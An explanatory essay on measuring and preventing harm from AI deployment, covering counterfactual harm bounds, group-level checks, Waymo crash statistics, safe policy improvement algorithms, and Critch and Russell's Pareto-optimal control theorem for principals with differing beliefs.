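Anyone the AI harms would have succeeded without it but fails with it, so the upper limit is the smaller of two groups: those who would succeed without the AI and those who fail with it. A larger trial will not narrow the range, because we still see each patient's result either with the AI or without it, but not both.

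Information about the patients can narrow this range. Suppose half of them have a single complaint, and their success rate falls from 90 to 80 percent with the AI. The other half have several complaints, and their rate rises from 10 to 40 percent. The overall rate is still 50 percent without the AI and 60 percent with it. But the formula now shows that the AI harms 10 to 20 percent of the first half and 0 to 10 percent of the second. That is 5 to 15 percent of all patients, even though the overall success rate went up.

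Kallus proves that averaging the ranges this way gives the tightest limits the data allow. These limits shrink to a single number only if, for each type of patient, the result is certain under at least one of the two options.

The clinic could use the AI only for patients with several complaints, whose success rate it raises. This would remove the proven harm, because no known type of patient would be worse off on average. But the AI might still harm up to 10 percent of these patients, who make up half the total, or 5 percent of all patients.

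Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard benefits for unemployed people with two kinds of job counseling, public and private. Success meant finding work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counseling would slightly raise the success rate, so a policymaker might well approve it. The lower limit on the share of people who would be worse off was zero when the analysis used no information about the jobseekers, but adding that information raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The change would therefore leave some people without work who would otherwise have found it.

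The method cannot identify these people. It also describes only the population in the experiment and can miss harm that the chosen outcome does not measure.

A clinic can sometimes have a doctor type notes while the AI writes its own from the same consultation, and a reviewer can compare the two versions. But the patient receives only one course of treatment, so the clinic cannot observe what the other notes would have led to.

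### Whether hidden harm should guide decisions

After the trial, the director still has to decide whether it matters if h is 0 or 40, given that the success rate rises by ten points either way.

Suppose she regards harming a patient as twice as bad as failing to help one. If the AI helps 10 + h of every 100 patients and harms h, she scores it at (10 + h) − 2h = 10 − h. She should install it if h is below 10 and refuse it if h is above 10, but she can't learn from the trial which is true. If she gives harms and benefits equal weight, the score is 10 whatever h is, so she doesn't need to know h.

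Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and his collaborator Scott Mueller think decision-makers should consider what would have happened to each person under a different choice. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) quotes them as calling this counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies". Their view has some intuitive appeal because many people think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died.

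The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do harm in practice. They defend standard statistical decision theory, which here would mean choosing the option with the better expected results for patients.

The danger is clear if "success" in the trial means survival. If h is 20, a director who counts harm double will refuse the AI, and ten more patients in every 100 will die. More generally, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach will usually select a policy that lets more people die. The paper also questions supporters' claim that the approach matches medical ethics and legal practice.

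Mueller and Pearl gave an example in which only counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. The *Rejoinder* replies that they used the available non-experimental data only in that analysis. It argues that when both methods use the same information, they always give the same answer about whether a treatment is harmful.

A more basic disagreement is whether h refers to anything. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl holds that any probabilistic causal model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables, and Dawid denies it. If Pearl is right, there is a fact about how each patient would have done with typed notes. But if Dawid is right, a patient may simply have had a 50 percent chance of success, which the AI raised to 60. It would then be hard to say that the AI harmed her, even if she got the wrong care. The paper supports one of Dawid's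 main claims, even by Pearl's own standards.

The dispute matters here because the no-one-worse-off test, applied to individuals ex post, is a counterfactual rule that gives harm absolute priority over benefit. The critics' objections therefore apply to it especially strongly. The limits on h still seem useful as a warning. When the lower limit is above zero, the clinic can look for a type of patient who does worse on average with the AI and stop using it for them. Both sides could probably accept that, since success rates alone would justify it.

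### Checking groups instead

If individual losses are hard to establish, the practical alternative is to compare averages for groups. This can reveal losses like those in the sleep apnea model from Suriyakumar and colleagues, which made more errors for women over 60 but fewer overall. Across several clinical prediction tasks, they found that personalization often failed to improve predictions for at least one group that had to report its data. They trace these failures to standard practices in model development.

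The check requires training only one additional model, because both models can make a prediction for the same patient. A developer could count the patients whose prediction changed from right to wrong. Once doctors start acting on the predictions, the developer can again see only one of the two results for each patient.

Group averages are also subject to sampling error. Suppose the clinic runs its trial on 1,000 group 3 patients with the AI and 1,000 without it, and the success rate is near 50 percent in both. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference will extend about 4.4 percentage points in each direction. The trial could easily miss a true loss of two points, so a report of "no significant harm" would be very weak evidence that group 3 is no worse off. The clinic would need about 4,800 patients on each side to narrow the interval to two points in each direction.

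Dividing patients more finely brings the check closer to individuals but leaves fewer patients in each group. It also produces more false alarms. If the clinic tests 20 groups for harm at the usual 5 percent level, and the AI has no effect on any of them, the clinic should still expect about one group to look worse off.

### Driverless cars

Road traffic provides much larger samples, and an official proposal for automated vehicles closely resembles the no-one-worse-off test for groups. In 2020 the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by 14 independent experts. Its first recommendation is that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm to road users compared with conventional driving. It also specifies that "no category of road user", such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should face more risk than with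 conventional driving.

The report also does not allow less congestion or pollution to make up for an increase in physical harm. It applies the requirement separately to every new model and software update, so a company cannot use its safer cars to offset a more dangerous one.

Another recommendation goes beyond preventing losses. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, regulators could require automated cars to slow down near them or give them more space. This might leave other road users less space, but the total harm to them should not rise above its current level.

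In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organization, welcomed the report but wanted a stronger stance on the safety baseline. The experts had left companies, regulators and researchers to define the exact benchmark together, and had warned that conclusive statistics might take decades because serious crashes are rare and automated cars often drive in easier conditions than people do.

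Useful figures arrived sooner than that for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026. It compares its crashes with the number it would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes that caused an injury, whoever was at fault.

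| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Cyclists | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | −84% |

Another version of Waymo's safety page, apparently based on more miles, gives reductions of 93, 86 and 82 percent. People in cars seem to benefit less in some kinds of crash. Waymo counted 73 rear-end crashes with injuries against an expected 139, a reduction of 48 percent.

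These are the company's own figures, although earlier work on the method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected numbers would fall to about 55, 38 and 26. Waymo's cars would still do better in all three categories, by roughly 76 to 89 percent.

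The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The overall crash rate ranged from 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

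On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars meet the European standard fairly comfortably for the categories in the table. But the comparison is with average human driving, which includes drunk and tired drivers, and it assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. If the taxis replace some bus trips and walks, they add traffic. They would have to multiply the miles driven more than thirteenfold to cancel out the benefit to pedestrians, so this is unlikely to change the conclusion. A bigger problem is that an average for all pedestrians could hide a loss for children and wheelchair users, whom the European experts single out as possibly more vulnerable.

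Testing every software update separately also takes a lot of driving. Human drivers, at the benchmark rate, have a crash that injures a cyclist about once every 3.9 million miles. An update would need to cover roughly 12 million miles without such a crash before the company could say, with 95 percent confidence, that it was safer for cyclists than human drivers. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so this would take it almost three weeks. A company that drives a hundredth as much would need more than five years.

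Waymo's cars were involved in six crashes that injured pedestrians. Any number of these crashes, from none to all six, might also have happened with human drivers. If even one injured pedestrian would otherwise have been unharmed, the cars fail an ex post test for individuals, even though they seem to have prevented other injuries.

### An algorithm that waits for evidence

Both the clinic and Waymo deploy first and look for losses afterward. An algorithm can instead block a change until the data suggest the change is safe. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) presents one for systems that make a series of decisions, such as choosing a patient's treatment day by day.

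The algorithm begins with records of what happened under an existing policy, which serves as the baseline. It also has several objectives, each with its own score. In their work these are goals such as patient survival, but we could make each group's welfare a separate objective. The aim is a new policy that, with high probability, does no worse than the baseline on any objective, apart from a small tolerance. The algorithm works as follows:

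1. It uses the records to estimate what each action leads to in each situation, and how well that scores on every objective.
2. It calculates a margin of error for each action in each situation. The margin is large for actions that appear only a few times in the records.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest weighted total score, using weights that the user has chosen.
4. It restricts that search in two ways. The policy can move only a little toward or away from actions with large margins of error, and in every situation the estimated effect of the change must be zero or better for every objective.

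Suppose the clinic already uses an AI note-taker in 20 percent of consultations and wants to use it more. The margin of error is 0.4 for the AI and 0.1 for typed notes, and the clinic limits uncertain changes to 0.1. If it moves a share s of consultations from typing to the AI, the first restriction requires s × (0.4 + 0.1) ≤ 0.1, so s can be at most 0.2. The clinic can therefore raise its use of the AI from 20 to 40 percent, and can raise it further once it has more data.

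The second restriction may forbid even that. If the estimates are +10 for group 1, +3 for group 2 and −1 for group 3, any move toward the AI lowers group 3's score, so the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged, however much weight group 1 gets. The baseline is always available when no improvement qualifies.

Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. A method that simply maximized the weighted total often did worse than the baseline on one of the two objectives, however much data it had. Another method, which required every estimated effect to be non-negative but did not account for margins of error, failed often when data were scarce. The new algorithm kept its failure rate below the target of 10 percent, except when the researchers made the limit on uncertain changes too loose.

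They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival, for which a higher score is better, and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely used, for which a lower score is better.

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Maximize survival alone | 97.7 | 27.6 |
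| New algorithm, all weight on survival | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| New algorithm, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Nobody has tried the policy in the second row on patients. Its impressive score is an estimate from old records, and the policy relies on treatments that rarely appear in them. It recommended drugs to raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 situations where doctors most often gave none, compared with 93 for the new algorithm with equal weights. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use in a hospital.

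The formal guarantee is weaker than the experiments suggest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline on any objective by no more than:

ε × v_max / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the limit on uncertain changes, v_max is the largest value a policy could achieve, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. In both sets of experiments γ was 0.99, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the permitted loss by 100. Even with ε at 0.01, the smallest value in the main grid-world tests, the permitted loss is as large as v_max. With ε at 0.1 it is ten times v_max, which is more than any policy could lose. The low failure rates are therefore better evidence for the algorithm than the guarantee is.

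A second algorithm in the same paper avoids this problem by testing each new policy on data it has set aside. It accepts the policy only if the lower end of a confidence interval is at or above the baseline for every objective. It divides the permitted chance of error among the objectives, so each added objective makes the test harder to pass. Its estimates also tend to be noisy, and the first algorithm, with well-chosen settings, achieved larger improvements from the same amount of data.

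Both algorithms protect averages, so if group 3's average is an objective, either could accept a policy that raises 80 patients to 65 and drops 20 to 40. Neither protects anyone whose welfare is not an objective. The guarantees also assume that the world still behaves as it did in the records, which might not be true if patients speak less freely once they know software is listening.

The chance of error also grows with each update to the clinic's policy. With δ at 10 percent and independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten updates breaks the guarantee can reach 65 percent. If each update uses the previous policy as its baseline, the baseline can drift.

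## Pareto-optimal policies for principals who hold different beliefs

The algorithms that Satija and colleagues tested estimate everyone's prospects from a single set of records. People who want to share an AI system may have no such records, and may disagree about what will happen once the system is running. If each of them judges the system by their own expectations, a Pareto-optimal system must give more and more weight to the interests of whoever predicts its observations best, and less and less to everyone else's.

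### Fixed weights when everyone agrees on the odds

The economist John Harsanyi addressed the simpler case, in which everyone has the same beliefs, in 1955. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarizes his result: if every individual maximizes expected utility, and a planner who chooses for all of them does so too and follows the Pareto principle, then the planner must be maximizing a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

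For example, suppose the clinic's director counts each point for groups 1 and 2 once and each point for group 3 w times. Option B then scores 135 + 60w and option C scores 170 + 48w, so C wins if w is below about 2.9 and B wins if it is above. Option A never wins, whatever weights she gives the three groups, because a coin toss between B and C gives every group more on average than A does.

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify which weights the director should use. It also does not require her to know how group 3's points compare with group 1's, because she could offset any change in group 3's units by adjusting its weight.

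Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors proved the theorem in several other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a planner who violates the Pareto principle only slightly must still come close to maximizing a weighted sum.

However, the theorem depends on shared beliefs. When people disagree about the odds, a planner who uses fixed weights can miss arrangements that they would all prefer.

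### A bet about a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an AI that makes decisions on behalf of two or more stakeholders, called principals. These could be family members who share domestic robots or companies that share a security system, but Critch was mainly concerned about nations. If two countries cannot agree on how a jointly owned AI should behave, each may build its own and race the other, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. He therefore wanted to know how a shared system would have to behave to be as attractive as possible to both sides.

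In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. They must give the robot its instructions before anyone sees the cake.

| Instructions | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
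| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Bet | All to Alice | All to Bob | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the bet, and each expects to gain seven points from it, so the instructions to split are not Pareto-optimal.

The bet is attractive only because Alice and Bob disagree. Whatever color the cake is, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, for a total of 30 instead of the 40 they would get by splitting it. If they agreed on the odds, their expected utilities under the bet would add up to 30, so at least one of them would expect less than 20 and refuse. Their disagreement must also be large enough. If they are equally confident in different colors, both will want to bet only if each is more than two-thirds sure.

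### The control theorem

Critch and Russell's general result covers an AI that makes a series of decisions. They describe each principal's view of the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of its surroundings. Each principal's model contains four things:

- the states the world could be in;
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
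- the probability of each observation the AI might make in each state;
- the value the principal places on each possible course of events.

The principals can disagree about all four, but they must agree on what actions are available to the AI, what it could observe and how many steps it will take.

A policy is a rule that tells the AI what to do after each possible history of observations and actions. A principal's prior is the set of probabilities they assign before the AI starts observing. Critch and Russell judge Pareto optimality by each principal's expected utility, calculated from that principal's own prior.

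Critch and Russell also assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's priors. Alice knows what Bob believes, Bob knows that she knows it, and so on, but neither wants to change their mind as a result.

This assumption is compatible with a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, partly because Alice and Bob need not start from the same prior. Aumann proved that people who do start from the same prior cannot disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. A summary of *Servant of Many Masters* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, mentions some confusion about how the paper's result fits with Aumann's.

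Critch defended the use of different priors in a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, arguing that it is very unrealistic to assume people share a prior when they differ in genes, culture and education. But he doubted that people ever fully understand what they disagree about. In his experience, if they keep talking, they always find some confusion or difference in information behind the dispute. This seems right, but it is awkward for his theorem, which, like Aumann's, requires common knowledge.

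The proof turns the problem of serving two principals into the problem of serving one:

1. The AI can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one to the end. Each principal's expected utility from this mixture is the weighted average of what they expect from the two policies. Plot every policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, and the points fill a polygon without any dents.
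2. Pareto-optimal policies lie on the outer edge of the polygon. For any point there, we can find weights w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, adding up to 1, so that no other policy has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities.
3. Now imagine a hidden coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's with probability w₂. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and the AI's goal is her utility. If it lands on Bob's side, the same is true of his beliefs and his utility. An AI with a single owner, uncertain about the coin, would maximize exactly the weighted sum from step 2.
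4. Such an AI would treat each observation as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alice's side becomes proportional to w₁ times the probability that her prior gave to what the AI has seen.

(A weight of zero needs some care. If Bob's weight is zero, the AI might pass up a free gain for him, which is not Pareto-optimal in the usual sense. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, avoids the problem with a looser definition of optimality.)

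The result is what Critch and Russell call the Pareto-optimal control theorem. At every step, the AI must choose the action that maximizes:

w₁ · P₁(observations | actions) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations | actions) · E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations | actions) is the probability Alice's prior assigned to the AI's observations so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility Alice would expect from the action after updating her beliefs on those observations. The second half of the formula contains the same terms for Bob.

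If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs about the world, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they don't affect the choice and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot's three options now score as follows:

- All to Alice: 0.45 × 30 = 13.5
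- Half each: 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10
- All to Bob: 0.05 × 30 = 1.5

The robot gives Alice the whole cake. If the cake is green, the numbers are reversed and Bob gets it, so the formula reproduces the bet.

A robot that kept its weights fixed after seeing the cake could not do this. Let r be Alice's fixed weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). These scores don't depend on the cake's color, so the robot gives Bob the cake if r is below one-third, splits it if r is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives it to Alice if r is above two-thirds.

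It could use the color only to break a tie. When r is one-third, the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than half and cannot expect more than 20. Bob is in the same position when r is two-thirds, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

The hidden coin in the proof is a convenient fiction that determines both how the world works and whose utility is the "correct" one to pursue, though the two have no real connection. Critch notes in the earlier paper that many people would consider this a category mistake. Alice's good guess about the color of a cake is evidence that she knows something about cakes, but she gets more because both principals agreed to the bet, not because the guess shows that she deserves it.

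### How the weights drift

When an AI runs for years, each observation settles another bet like the one over the cake, and the effects on the principals' weights accumulate.

Suppose the AI regularly receives a signal that is either on or off. Alice expects it to be on 60 percent of the time and Bob expects 50 percent. After 100 observations it has been on 60 times. If they started with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is now:

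(0.6 / 0.5)⁶⁰ × (0.4 / 0.5)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

Alice therefore has about 88 percent of the total weight, although Bob was off by only ten percentage points. If the signal continues at the same rate, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's will be about 56 to 1 after 200 observations and about 420 to 1 after 300.

Now suppose the robot divides a new cake after each signal, and the signal has nothing to do with cakes. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's. At this rate, her weight passes that point after about 35 observations, and from then on Bob gets no cake unless the signals change.

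Bob agreed to this because he expected the opposite. He thought the signal would be on about 50 times in 100, which would make the ratio 7.7 to 1 in his favor. The weight moves toward whoever's prediction is closer, so neither of them needs to be exactly right. If the signal is on 55 times in 100, halfway between their predictions, their weights stay almost equal.

The signal also doesn't have to matter to anyone. If the clinic's AI treated its patients this way, it could give group 3's welfare less weight because the group misjudged how many people would catch flu that winter.

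Economists had found similar patterns in markets before Critch and Russell's work. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, note that Pareto-optimal allocations among people with different priors typically depend on the history of events. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine whether each consumer "vanishes or survives" in the long run. They also found that markets favor people who learn from experience, provided that their prior did not rule out the truth. Among those who learn, all else being equal, the number of possibilities they started with also matters.

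Learning would help Bob a great deal, but only over a long period. Suppose he starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and updates after each observation. After 100 observations with the signal on 60 times, the ratio is about 8 to 1 in Alice's favor, slightly worse for him than if he had stayed at 50 percent. After 1,000 observations with the signal on 600 times, it is about 26 to 1, compared with more than 500 million to 1 if he had stayed at 50 percent. Bob keeps losing ground even while learning, because Alice happened to be right from the beginning.

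### When the loser wants to leave

Suppose that without the robot, Alice and Bob would split the cake themselves, so their baseline is 20 each. The bet passes a no-one-worse-off test applied ex ante using each person's own beliefs, because each expects 27. But if the cake is red, Bob ends up with nothing, 20 points below his baseline.

Bob has a strong reason to withdraw once he sees the red cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge this when they discuss contracts between people who disagree, suggesting that making the implicit bets explicit could make negotiations more successful, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled.

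If either person can insist on splitting the cake after seeing its color, the loser always will, and each can expect only 20 points. The gain of seven points exists only if someone can hold the loser to the agreement. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case in which principals keep some active control over the system.

Requiring the robot to respect a baseline when it chooses the starting weights may seem to protect Bob. The table shows what the robot does for each range of weights.

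| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The baseline of 20 rules out some weights. Alice would reject the first two rows and Bob would reject the last two, so her starting weight must be between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 18 to 82 percent. But every weight strictly inside that range produces the same bet, so the baseline stops either principal from dominating at the start but doesn't change what the loser of the bet gets.

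At exactly 2/11 or 9/11, the robot can also choose at random between the policies in neighboring rows. Critch points out that the weights alone don't determine which of these mixtures to use, and that some might leave a principal below their "best alternative to negotiated agreement", negotiators' term for this kind of baseline. At 2/11, for example, Alice would insist that the robot choose the bet at least two times in nine, since otherwise she would expect less than 20. These mixtures help Bob when the cake is red, but Alice still gets nothing when it is green.

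A guarantee that applied after the robot saw the cake would protect the loser, but it would lower both principals' expected utility beforehand. Suppose the robot follows the bet half the time and splits the cake the other half. Once the color is known, the loser can expect 10 and the winner 25. Before that, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from always betting but more than the 20 from always splitting. To guarantee the loser 20, the robot would have to split every cake, which would eliminate the gains from betting.

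So Alice and Bob cannot have both the full benefit of a Pareto-optimal policy and a guarantee that neither will regret it. Which they should choose probably depends on how bad it is to lose. Losing a cake does little harm, but two nations that share a powerful AI might not accept a small chance of losing all influence over it, and the losing nation might use force to get out of the agreement.

### A robot on a frozen lake

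Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the theorem. They placed it in FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal and may slip on the ice, which they modified to include two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20 percent chance of sending it to the wrong square.

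The program uses the hidden coin directly by tracking the probability that the agent is in principal 1's world, which is also the weight it gives to principal 1's goal. Before the agent starts moving, a standard approximate method computes good actions for 331 sample beliefs.

In the first experiment, principal 1 was right and the ice was not slippery. The agent set off toward goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned around and headed for goal 1. Principal 2 had assigned those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, while principal 1 had been certain of them, so the ratio of their weights shifted by a factor of about six in principal 1's favor.

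In the second experiment the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so the weight on goal 1 fell to zero. It could never recover, because multiplying zero by later probabilities still gives zero. A principal who is completely sure of something risks losing all weight this way after a single observation, which even a 0.1 percent doubt would prevent.

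Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal would view the agent over time. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in the world that the loser believed in and averaged the rewards. When principal 1 was right, principal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned toward goal 1, and then expected much less. When principal 2 was right, principal 1 lost hope at the first slip. The researchers note that parties in this position may be tempted to end their cooperation. The simulated principals could not do this, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not how people would respond to it.

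### Criticism and later work

NIPS 2018 accepted the paper and made its three reviews public. One reviewer called the work "conceptually genius" in some sense but doubted that people would want such an agent, because in practice they often choose a fair arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. The reviewer also thought that principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

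Another reviewer wanted stronger experiments, since the theory is about agents that see only part of their surroundings but the agent in the frozen lake experiment can see everything. The third objected to the phrase "reinforcement learning" in the title, because the agent calculates its actions from models it already has instead of learning them from rewards.

The method doesn't remove the incentive to lie about one's beliefs, as the cake example shows. The third reviewer thought it would, because the method favors whoever explains the observations best.

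Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red but claims to be only 50 percent sure, and the robot believes her. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives her the whole cake if it is red, because that scores 7.5 and splitting scores 6. But if the cake is green, splitting now scores 14 and giving it all to Bob scores 13.5, so Alice gets half. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, two points more than if she had told the truth. Bob expects only 18, which is below his baseline.

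In the first version of this work, Critch listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem. He worried that people might misstate their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal to get a higher starting weight. He also listed the problem that people can learn from each other. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should not simply bet against him. She might do better to offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information. Critch also notes that two nations would be unlikely to agree to a Pareto-optimal policy that served only one of them.

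By the time he spoke to Filan, Critch was more critical of the result than most of its reviewers had been. He said it is partly a negative result and that he does not regard it as a recommendation. People might sign up to a shared AI because it looks excellent to each of them, and those with mistaken beliefs could then "end up getting really screwed over". In his view, the theorem shows a conflict between cooperation and fairness, because people agree to share a system on the basis of bets that also harm whoever has mistaken beliefs.

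Filan replied that some institutions already reward people for knowing more, and seem to work reasonably well. In a stock trade, for example, the better informed person has an advantage. Critch, who once worked in finance, agreed that the stock market does some good, but he doubted that everyone accepts it. He pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests and to the way markets concentrate wealth among those with the best forecasts.

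The comparison with the stock market is helpful, but it probably makes the AI look safer than it is. An investor who does badly can stop trading or buy an index fund, but Bob can do neither once he has committed to a policy that settles a bet at every step.

Some economists have looked for ways to limit such bets in markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge welfare when people hold different beliefs, and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits, transaction costs or other restrictions on trade are desirable. A shared AI could have a similar restriction, such as a minimum weight for each principal, but the principals would then give up some of the gains they expect.

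In the interview, Critch's preferred remedy was for principals to share information before and during the system's operation, so that they have less to bet on. The paper gives no method for this. He also said the work had attracted scattered interest but not much follow-up research.

More recent theory has mostly returned to Harsanyi's question of how a group should combine its members' preferences. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) allows for people who cannot always say which option they prefer. It finds that the Pareto principle still leads to a weighted sum of utilities, and that the principle is harder to follow than earlier results suggested.

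*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also reaches an impossibility result, and narrows the principle in response. Under one of its proposals, a group must respect a unanimous preference only when its members' tastes over the options don't conflict. Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, so this rule would not require their robot to honor the bet, even though both asked for it.

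## Whether agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs should count

Alice and Bob are considering a bet on the color of a cake. Alice gets the cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Both prefer the bet to splitting the cake, and nobody else has a stake in it, so the bet is a Pareto improvement judged by each person's own beliefs. But they prefer it for opposite reasons, since Alice expects the cake to be red and Bob expects it to be green.

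Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on a choice that arises only because differences in beliefs and differences in values cancel each other out. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other economists for years before a journal published it.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge, and an international organization will pay for it. One group expects a large influx of foreign goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening the way they live. Mongin argues that the organization should give no weight to this agreement when deciding whether to build.

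He argues that a planner needs reasons for preferring one option to another, and that a bare list of people's preferences does not supply any. Under the Pareto principle, the planner can draw only on the reasons people have for their preferences. Here those reasons conflict, so the planner cannot adopt them all. The planner may still decide that one group is right and build the bridge, but then the case for it rests on that group's reasons and not on everyone's agreement.

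The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated the problem in 2004 with a duel that both men expect to win. Suppose each values winning at 10, walking away at 0 and losing at −40 (these numbers are invented). If each is 90 percent sure that he will win, each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so both prefer to fight. But the two values will add up to −30 whoever wins, so even someone who knew nothing about their shooting could be certain that at least one of them was making a serious mistake.

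### Why a planner cannot honor every agreement

In 1995 Mongin proved that a planner who tries to honor all such agreements runs into a contradiction. Suppose the planner has to meet two conditions:

- She maximizes expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function, just as each individual does.
- She follows the Pareto principle, so she prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does.

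If people differ in both beliefs and values, and some technical conditions hold, the planner can meet both requirements only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no planner can meet both.

The cake shows where the trouble comes from. Compare the bet with its reverse, in which Bob gets a red cake and Alice gets a green one. Each of them expects 27 from the bet and only 3 from the reverse, so the planner has to prefer the bet. Let q be the probability she gives to red, a the value she places on Alice getting the cake, and b the value she places on Bob getting it. She prefers the bet only if:

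qa + (1 − q)b > qb + (1 − q)a, which simplifies to (2q − 1)(a − b) > 0

A planner who values Alice and Bob equally is indifferent between the bet and its reverse, so she ignores a preference they both hold. To share that preference, she must either think red is more likely and favor Alice, or think green is more likely and favor Bob.

The robot in Critch and Russell's control theorem can honor the bet because its hidden coin links whose utility counts to how the world works. Mongin's framework rules out such links.

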